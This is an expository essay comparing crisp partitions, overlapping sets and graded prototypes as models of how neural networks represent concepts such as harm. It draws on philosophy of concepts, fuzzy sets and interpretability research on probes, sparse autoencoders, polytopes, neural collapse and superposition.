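# Crisp partitions, overlapping sets and graded prototypes as models of concepts in neural networks

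## Three models of a category and what a network offers to test them

A concept allows a person or a machine to treat different things as the same kind of thing. Someone with the concept of a chair can sit on a chair they have never seen, and someone with the concept of harm can recognise a new way of hurting people. Philosophers have argued about what form concepts take since antiquity, and psychologists have run experiments on it for about a century. Researchers can now also study the question in artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognition. A network turns every input into long lists of numbers, which researchers can read, compare and alter. If a network has anything like a concept of harm, those numbers should contain a pattern for it, and the pattern should have a shape.

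In the first model, a category is a cell of a crisp partition, like a postal district in a city where every address falls in exactly one district. In the second, it is a set that overlaps with other sets, like the clubs of a town, where one resident may belong to four and a neighbour to none. In the third, it is a region of graded membership around a typical case, or prototype. Some streets are clearly in the city centre, others are less clearly so the farther out they lie, and the centre has no sharp boundary.

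The choice among the three models of a category has practical consequences. Here, a learned value means a trained disposition to favour or avoid whatever falls under some concept, such as a chatbot's trained disposition to avoid causing harm. Anyone who wants to change a learned value, or check that a network has it, needs some idea of what the concept covers.

### Definitions, family resemblances and best examples

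In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what piety is and rejects a list of pious people or actions as an answer. He wants to know what all pious things share. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the classical view to such passages. On this view, a complex concept can be analyzed into conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Hume, for example, defined a miracle as an event that violates the laws of nature and that God caused. An event is a miracle if and only if it meets both conditions, and being a miracle does not come in degrees. Some defenders explicitly add that an analysis must fix a precise extension (the set of cases to which the concept applies), so that every possible thing is definitely in or out.

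According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), much of the theory's appeal is that the same components explain how we learn a concept, how we apply it and what it refers to. We learn the concept of a bachelor by combining "unmarried" and "man", and we classify someone by checking both conditions. The concept refers to whoever meets them. But sharp definitions don't guarantee a partition, since "bachelor" and "dentist" can both be sharply defined while some bachelors are dentists. A partition also requires the concepts to exclude one another and together cover every case, which needs a separate argument.

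Philosophers have searched for definitions for more than two thousand years, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree on few beyond those of ordinary concepts such as bachelor and sister and some concepts in logic and mathematics. Words like "bald" and "old" also seem to have no exact border. Defenders of definitions reply that perhaps there is an exact border between the bald and the rest, but nobody knows where it is. The philosopher Georges Rey also pointed out that what it is to look like a bird differs from what it is to be one, so people may sort birds by typical signs even if the concept has a strict definition. Rey's distinction applies fairly well to networks, since a network might sort its inputs by cues that usually accompany harm even though the people who trained it had a definition of harm in mind.

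Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the assumption that everything in a category must share a common element. *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reprints the passage with a commentary by Shawver. Wittgenstein asks the reader to look for what board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses have in common. Many of them involve competition, but patience does not, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. He finds only a network of similarities, like those among members of a family, who share build, gait and eye colour in different combinations. He compares the concept of number to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres and not from one that runs its whole length. An imagined opponent answers that the games do share something, namely the disjunction of all these properties, which Wittgenstein dismisses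 as playing with words.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, expressed the idea in terms of features that can be counted. Take four items with the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Neighbours share a letter, no letter belongs to all four, and the first item has nothing in common with the last. Each letter picks out a set of items, and the set for C overlaps with those for B and D. Rosch and Mervis then had 400 students list the attributes of everyday things, with a minute and a half for each. The things were twenty items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. In four of the categories a single attribute held for all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes often failed to distinguish the category, since "you eat it" is true of fruit but also of many other things. These results make it unlikely that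 people rely on a list of common features when they use the word "furniture", though they do not rule out a definition that people cannot put into words in ninety seconds.

The overlapping-sets model draws on Wittgenstein's idea of criss-crossing family resemblances but adds sharp boundaries, which he would not have wanted. He wrote that nobody has drawn the boundary of "game", though anyone may draw one for a special purpose.

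The idea of graded membership comes from both psychology and engineering. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch argues that most, if not all, categories lack clear-cut boundaries, but that people can still tell them apart by attending to clear cases. Rosch uses "prototype" to mean the clearest case of a category, as measured by people's judgments of how good an example something is. These judgments are reliable and predict how fast people classify things. Rosch calls talk of "the" prototype a "convenient grammatical fiction", and says the findings constrain theories of how the mind stores categories but do not establish any one of them.

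The mathematics of grades is ten years older than the attribute lists. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, begins with classes that have doubtful members. In his example, dogs are animals and rocks are not, but starfish and bacteria are uncertain cases. He gives every object a number between 0 and 1 for its degree of membership. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, he suggests 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He calls the choice of values subjective, but once they are chosen, the class is as exact as any other mathematical object.

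### The models in symbols

Let $X$ be the space of all cases. A crisp partition is a list of cells $C_1, \dots, C_k$ such that

$$C_i \cap C_j = \varnothing \ \text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_k = X.$$

The cells are disjoint and they cover the space, so each point gets exactly one label.

A family of overlapping sets is a list $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of subsets of $X$ in which two sets may intersect and some points of $X$ may lie in none. Each point has $n$ yes-or-no labels, one for each set.

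A graded concept is a membership function $\mu: X \to [0,1]$, and a family of $n$ such concepts gives each point $n$ numbers. A yes-or-no set, which Weisstein's *Fuzzy Set* calls "crisp", is the special case in which $\mu$ takes only the values 0 and 1. Zadeh extends the ordinary set operations point by point. Membership in "A or B" is the larger of the two grades, membership in "A and B" is the smaller, and membership in "not A" is $1 - \mu_A$. A case can therefore belong partly to A and partly to "not A", which is impossible with crisp sets.

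Zadeh insists that grades are not probabilities. An operation's grade of 0.37 in harm does not mean that 37 in 100 such operations turn out to be harmful. The grade can be intermediate even when every fact about the operation is known, because the word "harm" is imprecise.

Zadeh's definition allows a membership function of any form and makes no reference to a prototype. Prototype models add the condition that membership falls with distance from a central case. A precedent comes from work on conceptual spaces, Peter Gärdenfors's geometric theory of concepts. *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) bases membership on the greatest similarity between a point and any point of the concept's core, with a parameter that sets how fast membership drops towards zero. Another condition from the same tradition is convexity, which requires that any point between two members also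 be a member. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) includes convexity in its definition of a crisp concept and then allows graded concepts in the same space, so the geometry alone does not determine whether concepts have sharp boundaries.

### What a network offers

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. An activation vector is the list that one layer computes for one input, or, in a language model, for one word or word fragment in its context. It often has thousands of entries, each computed by a unit called a neuron. Researchers treat the vector as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and this space takes the place of $X$.

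A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Multiplying an activation vector by it entry by entry and adding up the products measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction. If the direction stands for a concept, a larger sum is usually taken to mean that the concept is more strongly present. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) reviews studies that build such directions from lists of words with opposite meanings and recover scales for size, danger, age and wetness. Those results come largely from older systems with one fixed vector per word. In current language models the vector changes with the context, and Plisiecki notes that it also carries information about syntax, punctuation and word frequency. Two texts may therefore lie close together because both concern injury or because both end in a question mark.

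A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activation vectors. A researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, records their vectors, and fits a direction and a cut-off that separate the two groups. If the probe also succeeds on inputs it was not fitted to, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers take a concept to be an ability. Having the concept of a cat, for instance, would mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. By that standard, a good probe shows only that the probe and the network together can tell cats from other things, not that the network has the concept.

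In superposition, a network stores more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions can contain only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can contain far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions with only a little interference, provided that few concepts are active at a time. A single neuron's activation then mixes contributions from several concepts.

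A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second network, trained on the activation vectors of the first and without labels. It has a large dictionary of units, called latents, and it must rebuild each activation vector $x$ from the few latents that are active on it. In the simplest design, latent $i$ has the value

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where training has set the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$. The autoencoder then adds up one direction per latent, each multiplied by the latent's value, to get $x$ back as nearly as it can. Researchers name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

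The receptive field of a latent is the set of activation vectors for which the latent's value is above zero. In the simplest design, it is everything on one side of a flat border. A latent therefore has both a sharp set, its receptive field, and a number, its strength inside that set, so the same unit fits both a description in terms of sets and one in terms of grades.

### Harm and care on two axes

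An invented example with two dimensions shows how the three models differ. The horizontal axis measures how much an act injures, and the vertical axis measures how much it heals. Assault lies at (4, 0), insult at (2, 0), surgery at (3, 3) and bandaging at (0, 4).

A crisp partition with a harm prototype at (4, 0) and a care prototype at (0, 4) assigns every act to the nearer prototype. The border is the line where injury equals healing. Surgery lies on this line, at a squared distance of 10 from each prototype. Because a partition must place every point in exactly one cell, surgery needs a tie-breaking rule, but nothing about surgery favors one rule over another.

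In the overlapping-sets model, something counts as harm if its injury is at least 1.5 and as care if its healing is at least 1.5. Surgery now belongs to both sets, so no tie-breaking rule is needed.

For graded membership, keep the prototypes and let $d$ be the distance to one of them, with

$$\mu = e^{-d^2/10}.$$

| Act | Position | Nearest prototype | Sets that contain it | Harm grade | Care grade |
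|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | (4, 0) | harm | harm | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Insult | (2, 0) | harm | harm | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Surgery | (3, 3) | tie | harm and care | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Bandaging | (0, 4) | care | care | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The grades depend on the width chosen for the formula. Changing the width from 10 to 20 raises surgery's harm grade from 0.37 to 0.61, and changing it to 5 lowers the grade to 0.14. The order of the acts stays the same, so it is more reliable than the values.

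Another weakness of distances is that they depend on the units. Suppose we double the numbers on the healing scale. The care prototype moves to (0, 8) and surgery to (3, 6), so surgery is now clearly nearer to care. The overlapping sets do not change, because the cut-off of 1.5 becomes 3 and the same acts pass it. A network comes without natural units or labelled axes, so any claim that an activation vector is close to a prototype depends on a choice of how to measure closeness.

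We can add a latent that reads the injury axis with an offset of −1.5. Its receptive field is the harm set, except for points exactly on the border. Its strength is 2.5 on assault, 1.5 on surgery, 0.5 on insult and zero on bandaging. Surgery therefore has a higher strength than insult, whereas insult has a much higher harm grade than surgery. Strength along a direction and closeness to a prototype are both graded, but they can rank the same cases differently.

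### How each model turns into the others

A threshold turns grades into sets. If every act with a harm grade of at least 0.3 counts as harm, and the same rule applies to care, the four acts are sorted as they were with the overlapping sets: assault and insult in harm, bandaging in care, and surgery in both. At a threshold of 0.5, surgery is in neither. *The Utility of Hedged Assertions in the Emergence of Shared Categorical Labels* (2016) uses regions of this kind, each with a prototype and a threshold, instead of dividing the whole space. A single threshold discards the differences in grade among members, but *Fuzzy Set Representation of a Prior Distribution* (2008) states that the sets at every level from 0 to 1 together determine the graded concept completely. A graded concept is therefore equivalent to a collection of sharp sets, each contained in those with lower thresholds.

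Counting how many items share each attribute can turn overlapping sets with sharp edges into a ranking of better and worse examples. Rosch and Mervis scored family resemblance this way. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that have it, then added up the weights for each item. In the category AB, BC, CD, DE, where each letter is an attribute, A and E get a weight of 1 and the other letters a weight of 2. The two middle items score 4 and the two outer ones 3, so the middle items are the better examples.

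Several sets also define a partition if one groups points by exactly which sets they belong to. Harm and care give four cells: harm only, care only, both and neither. Surgery is the only point in "both", and a friendly greeting at (0, 0) falls in "neither". With $n$ sets there are at most $2^n$ cells.

Assigning each point to its nearest prototype also produces a partition, as the harm-and-care border showed. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) reports the general construction from Gärdenfors's work, in which this rule divides a space with ordinary straight-line distance into convex cells, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. Picking the concept with the highest grade gives the same partition as long as all grades fall off at the same rate.

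Even partitions can give grades. Suppose nobody is sure where the harm prototype lies, and (3, 0), (3.5, 0) and (4.5, 0) are equally good candidates. Each gives a different sharp border between harm and care. Surgery falls on the harm side for the first two and on the care side for the third, so one might say that it is harm to degree two thirds. In *Measuring Graded Membership*, Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues tested an account of this kind with colours. They ran experiments to find where the typical blues and greens lie, and others to find how blue or green people judge various shades to be.

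These translations weaken an argument that is tempting when one works with networks. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly. In the example, the partition's border is where the direction "injury minus healing" crosses zero. The same direction also gives the ratio of the two grades, because

$$\ln \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}}}{\mu_{\text{care}}} = 0.8 \times (\text{injury} - \text{healing}).$$

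The harm set also has a flat border, along the injury axis. One would expect a linear probe to succeed under each of the three models, so its success favours none of them.

### What counts as a better fit

A modeller can describe almost any pattern in the terms of any model, so a model gains little support from fitting a pattern unless its description is also economical. Twenty overlapping sets may divide the space into more than a million cells. If the network really combines twenty independent features, a partition can record the outcome only by listing those cells. Similarly, one graded membership function can replace a large number of nested sets. Rosch thought that human categories deliver the most information for the least effort, but it isn't obvious that this holds for networks. Training rewards correct outputs, and a description that is short for a human analyst may not match how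 the network organises its computation.

Preferring simpler models also guards against a model that fits only because it is flexible, and testing predictions on new inputs checks for this directly. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, explain that a model of human categorisation that is too simple for its task cannot learn it, while one that is too complex fits the examples it has seen and fails on others. The four acts in the table cannot separate thresholded grades from overlapping sets, but a fifth act, torture, can if it is placed at (8, 0), with twice the injury of assault. Torture lies in both the harm cell and the harm set, but its harm grade is only 0.20, the same as the friendly greeting at (0, 0), because it is far from the prototype. If a network reacts more strongly to torture than to assault, this version of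 the graded model is wrong. A defender of the model can move the prototype outwards or measure along a direction instead of using distance, but the revised model then has to succeed on further cases.

The most demanding test is steering, which means changing the activation vectors while the network runs. Subtracting 2 from surgery's injury value moves it from (3, 3) to (1, 3). With overlapping sets, surgery leaves harm and stays in care. With graded membership, its harm grade falls from 0.37 to 0.17, but its care grade also rises from 0.37 to 0.82, because the point has moved closer to the care prototype. The edit therefore supports prototypes if the network starts treating surgery as a much better example of care, and overlapping sets if its handling of care doesn't change.

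As assault moves left along the injury axis, it leaves the harm set at an injury of 1.5. The partition classes it as harm until 0, where it reaches the border with care. Its harm grade falls continuously throughout.

Behaviour alone can mislead researchers about whether a concept is graded or sharp. A network with a graded concept might still switch suddenly from answering requests to refusing them, because a later layer applies a cut-off. A sharp concept can look graded when a researcher averages over many slightly different inputs. An edit can also produce a vector that no real input would, in which case the network's response reveals little about the concept. A convincing test therefore traces the effect of the edit through the later layers and compares the edited vectors with those that ordinary inputs produce.

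A single model need not fit every concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pluralist position on human concepts, in which people use prototypes to sort things quickly but some other structure to reason carefully. Similarly, a network could have sharp cells for grammatical number, overlapping sets for the topics of a text and a graded region for harm. Researchers would then have to apply the criteria to each concept separately.

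## The case for crisp partitions

The case for crisp partitions starts with operations in a network that produce sharp borders whatever the network has learned. An image classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the highest-scoring one. Ties aside, every image gets exactly one label, even a photograph of a cat on a lorry, so the classifier divides all possible images into non-overlapping cells.

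A language model's last step is similar. It scores every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or word fragment) as a candidate for the next one. If token $j$ has weights $W_j$ and an offset $b_j$, its score at the activation vector $z$ is $W_j \cdot z + b_j$. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show that picking the highest score amounts to picking the nearest centre, once each token has its own handicap:

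$$\|z - \tfrac{1}{2}W_j\|^2 - \left(b_j + \tfrac{1}{4}\|W_j\|^2\right) = \|z\|^2 - (W_j \cdot z + b_j).$$

Since $\|z\|^2$ is the same for all tokens, the token with the lowest value on the left has the highest score. The tokens therefore divide the space into convex cells, which closely resemble those of a Voronoi tessellation. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category as a union of cells.

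In their example of a category, the cell for "cat" belongs to both "pet" and "mammal", so dividing the space by token does not divide it into separate categories. Harm would be even harder to define this way, because whether a passage describes harm rarely depends on its next token alone. The borders also matter less if the model picks its next token at random according to the scores, since the odds are almost the same just either side of a border.

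### Linear regions and the polytope lens

Sharp borders also arise deeper inside a network. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the simplest common type of neuron, has the same formula as a latent in the simplest sparse autoencoder, so it is off on one side of a flat border and linear on the other. Once we fix which neurons are on, a network of ReLUs multiplies its input by one matrix and adds one vector. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex region called a polytope, and the polytopes partition the input space.

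With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer draws a line across a plane. The $n$-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the earlier lines cut it into at most $n$ pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from a single region, $n$ lines make at most

$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1 + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

regions, which is 56 for ten lines. Ten neurons have 1,024 conceivable on-off patterns, but at most 56 of them can occur in the plane. Real networks have thousands of dimensions and many layers, and the number of polytopes becomes enormous.

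In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed explaining networks in terms of these regions. They were dissatisfied with the view that an activation vector's direction carries its meaning and its length only the strength. If that view were right, lengthening the vector for a picture of a cougar should not change the classifier's answer, but when they tried it, the answer changed to cheetah. A longer vector can switch different neurons on in later layers, so a direction may keep its meaning only within a certain region.

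"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" gives each polytope a "spline code", a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Most clusters of activation vectors from an image classifier and from the language model GPT-2 had one recognisable subject, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the spline codes alone also gave recognisable groups, including one that put "http" and "https" together. In the trained image classifier, polytope borders were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference grew in layers nearer the output and was absent in an untrained network.

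Two other results were less favourable. The classifier's answer often changed in places with few borders, although the polytope lens had predicted many there. In GPT-2, the directions that Black and colleagues extracted with a standard factorisation method mostly had a single meaning across many polytopes, as expected if networks represent concepts as directions.

### Grouping the polytopes

A network has far more polytopes than concepts. Two neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one neuron, and the network usually treats them almost alike, so most of the borders between polytopes cannot be the edges of concepts. Black and colleagues reply that the unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes that transform their inputs in similar ways. But similarity comes in degrees, so a person or a clustering algorithm has to decide where each group ends, and the sharpness of the polytopes doesn't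 carry over to the groups.

The missing borders may appear in the network's behaviour. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and moved the activation vector after the first layer in small steps from one prompt's value to the other's. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between two similar prompts, one ending in a cloud of "mist" and the other in a cloud of "dust", it changed steadily. Hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along a path between dissimilar prompts, yet the output typically jumped only once. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random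 weights showed almost none. The Gemma models were an exception to the general pattern.

I think this is the best evidence that polytopes form larger groups with fairly sharp edges.

The edges may still separate predictions rather than concepts, since Janiak and colleagues located them by changes in the output, and the two endings of the house prompt call for different next words. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tolerate small pushes better in some directions than in others. A partition with elongated cells would have the same property, but distance from a cell's centre would then be a poor guide to how close a point is to the edge.

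Strict polytopes also require units like the ReLU. Many language models use smoother units, which blur the borders between polytopes, and their attention layers multiply activations from different words together. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such a model can still be rewritten as a single, nearly exact linear map for a given input. But each input gets its own map, whereas the inputs within a polytope would have to share one.

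### Neural collapse

Training can also push a network towards a partition. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which happens in image classifiers when training continues until the error on the training images is close to zero. In the last layer, each class's activation vectors move towards their mean, and the means of the different classes spread out evenly (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, *Structure Before Collapse*, 2026). The classifier's weights for each class also come to point towards that class's mean (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026).

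The angle between the means follows from a short calculation. Measured from their common centre, the $K$ class means $m_1, \dots, m_K$ add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $c$, then

$$0 = \|m_1 + \dots + m_K\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Three means lie 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. For ten classes the cosine is −0.11, slightly more than a right angle.

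A crisp partition describes a fully collapsed classifier almost perfectly. Each class occupies a single point in the last hidden layer, so the borders between classes could move a long way without changing any training image's label. If a robin and a penguin were both labelled "bird", they would have the same vector, so nothing in that layer would make the robin a better example of a bird. Cars would also be as far from trucks as from dogs.

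Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that the average cosine between class means, a common test for this arrangement, cannot detect it. After centring, the average is $-1/(K-1)$ for any $K$ means of equal length, whatever their directions. Suppose four classes have their means at the ends of a line, two at each end. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have −1, so the average is exactly −1/3, even though the two means at each end coincide. A researcher has to check that the individual cosines are all close to the same value.

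### Collapse in language models and in middle layers

Abrahao measured how far 14 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families are from collapse. He took activation vectors from near the end of each model, grouped them by the token that came next in the text, and sorted the tokens into ten categories. If the vectors had collapsed by token, those with the same next token would be identical. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was among vectors with the same next token, and 4–12% was between categories. In GPT-2 XL, the outlier, the shares were 69% and 28%. The shares showed no consistent trend with size between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, so a larger model would probably not collapse completely either.

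Abrahao's explanation is that the spread stores information about the context. Take a category with just two tokens. If all its vectors were identical, the model would have to give the same odds for the two tokens in every context. For this two-token case he proves that

$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I,$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean, $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token, and $I$ is the information that the context gives about the choice. $R$ is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' weights. With equally likely tokens, the minimum spread is $4I/R^2$. The extension to larger categories is still a conjecture.

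A spread-out cell can still have a sharp border, so these results rule out collapse without ruling out a partition. They do weaken one kind of evidence for a partition. Abrahao ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on random clouds of points with the same overall spread as the models' vectors but no linguistic structure. The clusters in the models' vectors were better separated than those in the random clouds by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75. A clustering algorithm will find clusters in almost anything, so finding them in a network is weak evidence of a partition by itself.

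The evidence from middle layers is more mixed. Several studies have found collapse in the intermediate layers of classifiers, according to *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), but how it arises in different types of layer is still unclear. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied language models that pick up a task, such as capitalising letters, from examples in the prompt. They measured the ratio of the spread within each task to the distance between tasks. In image classifiers, the corresponding ratio falls steadily from layer to layer. In Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and Mamba, it fell until the middle layers and then rose again. Transplanting a vector into a prompt without examples worked best at making the model perform the task when the vector came from the layer with the tightest clusters, so the clusters seem to matter to what the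 model does. But each of these prompts belonged to exactly one task, which is the situation most favourable to a partition.

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial language in which every input has one of two colours and one of four shapes. The model had to output one of eight combined labels, such as "red circle", and the labels gave no information that red circles and red squares share a colour. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape still had similar vectors. After 10,000 passes through the data, similarity depended mainly on the exact label. The vectors thus began arranged like overlapping sets and moved towards a partition. The label-based arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while the shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

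Language models are normally trained on fresh text instead of thousands of repetitions, so they may never reach the late stage. Abrahao's measurements during training suggest they develop differently. In the Pythia models, the categories' share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

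### Regions with their own directions

A partition doesn't need collapsed cells. The crudest version is a codebook, a fixed list of vectors in which one replaces each activation vector by the nearest entry. Engineers call this vector quantisation, and it throws away all differences within a cell. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep those differences with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that describes a vector in region $k$ as

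$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are its own directions of variation, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activation vectors at each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten directions per region. One region in Llama covers film and fiction genres, and its directions lead towards fantasy, television or spy stories. Another centres on the word "National", and its directions include one towards sports leagues and one towards committees and congresses.

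The baseline was a set of k-means centres, in effect a codebook, and its squared error was 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's. Sparse autoencoders are harder to rank against the mixture because the paper's text reports lower error for the autoencoders throughout, but its figures show lower error for the largest mixture at two of the four layers.

The mixture does not strictly define a partition, because it gives each vector a probability of belonging to each region. These probabilities add up to 1, and they express uncertainty about which single region produced the vector. They are not grades of membership in Zadeh's sense. The harm-and-care example shows the difference if we put two equally large, round regions at the prototypes, with the same width as before:

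| Act | Probability of the harm region | Harm grade |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Insult | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Surgery | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Greeting | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Torture | 0.998 | 0.20 |

Torture is far from both centres but much farther from care, so the mixture assigns it to the harm region with near certainty. Surgery cannot belong fully to both regions in the mixture, as it could if they were overlapping sets. The mixture is therefore best seen as a partition with uncertain borders. Shafran and colleagues assigned each vector to its most probable region when they reconstructed vectors or searched for concepts, which makes the mixture an ordinary partition.

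Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that carries a given fact, and change the model's answer by altering that part. When the fact was a place's continent, the mixture scored 85.7% on Gemma and 81.6% on Llama, against 71.7% and 70.6% for sparse autoencoders, and slightly beat the leading method trained with labels. It also beat sparse autoencoders on country and language. When the fact was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, it scored 80.2% and 70.5%, well below the leading labelled method at about 92%. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is somewhat tilted toward the mixtures, because Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's own training prompts.

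These scores are weaker evidence for regions than they look. On the geographical tasks, a single factor analyzer for the whole space did as well as the mixture, so dividing the space added nothing. On multiple choice, the single analyzer scored only about 35%, but this may be because it had too few directions rather than because it lacked regions. Principal component analysis, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, where it beat the mixture.

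The steering results are more favourable. Shafran and colleagues moved activation vectors part of the way towards a region's centre and had another model judge whether the resulting text was fluent and expressed the region's concept. The median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one layer. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. In a separate test on Gemma, moving towards the centre gave a mean score of 0.24, compared with 0.12 for adding the centre to the vector as if it were a direction. This suggests that the centre matters as a location. But a defender of prototypes would predict the same result, because moving towards a centre makes a case more typical.

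### Texts that fall under many concepts

An angry letter in French about a hospital bill falls under French, anger, medicine and money. A single partition must either give this combination its own cell or ignore some of the concepts. Fifteen independent yes-or-no features have 32,768 combinations, more than a partition into 32,000 regions can distinguish. Black and colleagues acknowledge that clustering works like a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time, and they would prefer to allow more.

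One reply is that a concept can cover several cells. Shafran and colleagues found a group of neighbouring regions for emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. But if concepts are unions of cells, they can overlap, as "pet" and "mammal" do.

A better reply is to give each domain its own partition. One partition could sort texts by language, another by subject and a third by tone. If each had 100 cells, the three together could distinguish a million combinations with only 300 entries. The artificial language of colours and shapes has this structure, since every input has exactly one colour and one shape. In natural language, grammatical number is a plausible case, because a noun in a sentence is normally either singular or plural.

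The reply works less well for harm and care, which don't exclude each other: surgery, for example, belongs to both. Each concept would therefore need its own partition, with one cell for the cases it covers and one for the rest. A collection of such two-cell partitions is the same as a family of overlapping sets.

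## The case for overlapping sets

In the overlapping-sets model, one activation vector can belong to several concepts at once. This is easy when each concept has its own dimension, as injury and healing do in the harm-and-care example, but a language model probably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. The case for overlapping sets therefore needs an explanation of how concepts can share dimensions and still combine, and superposition provides one.

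### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to draw on paper. The input is a list of $n$ numbers called features, which stand for the concepts that a larger network might track. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress the list $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then rebuild it:

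$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The network stores feature $i$ in the direction $W_i$, the $i$th column of the matrix $W$. To read the feature back, it measures how far $h$ extends along $W_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and replaces any negative result with zero.

How a network represents five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, the network represents the two most important ones on separate axes and leaves out the other three. If the features are equally important and each is active on only 5% of inputs, their five directions form a regular pentagon.

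Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Suppose that all directions have length 1 and that only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five outputs are

$$1, \quad 0.31, \quad -0.81, \quad -0.81, \quad 0.31.$$

The last four outputs should be zero. The ReLU alone removes the two negative errors, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct output to 0.69, but longer directions can make up for that. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the outputs are exactly 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. However, weak features then come out too weak, since a value of 0.5 comes back as 0.28. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias. A network without the ReLU cannot filter out the errors, and it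 never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. When all directions are equally long, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between its direction and every direction, its own included. In the pentagon, this gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

Five features at two fifths each use up the two dimensions.

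The pentagon arrangement can produce errors when several features are active together. Suppose, as before, that the directions have length 1 and the bias is −0.31. If two neighbouring features both have the value 1, the network correctly returns 1 for both and zero for the rest. If the two active features are not neighbours, they nearly cancel, and the network returns zero for both and 0.31 for the absent feature between them. When each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs, so these errors add little to the training loss.

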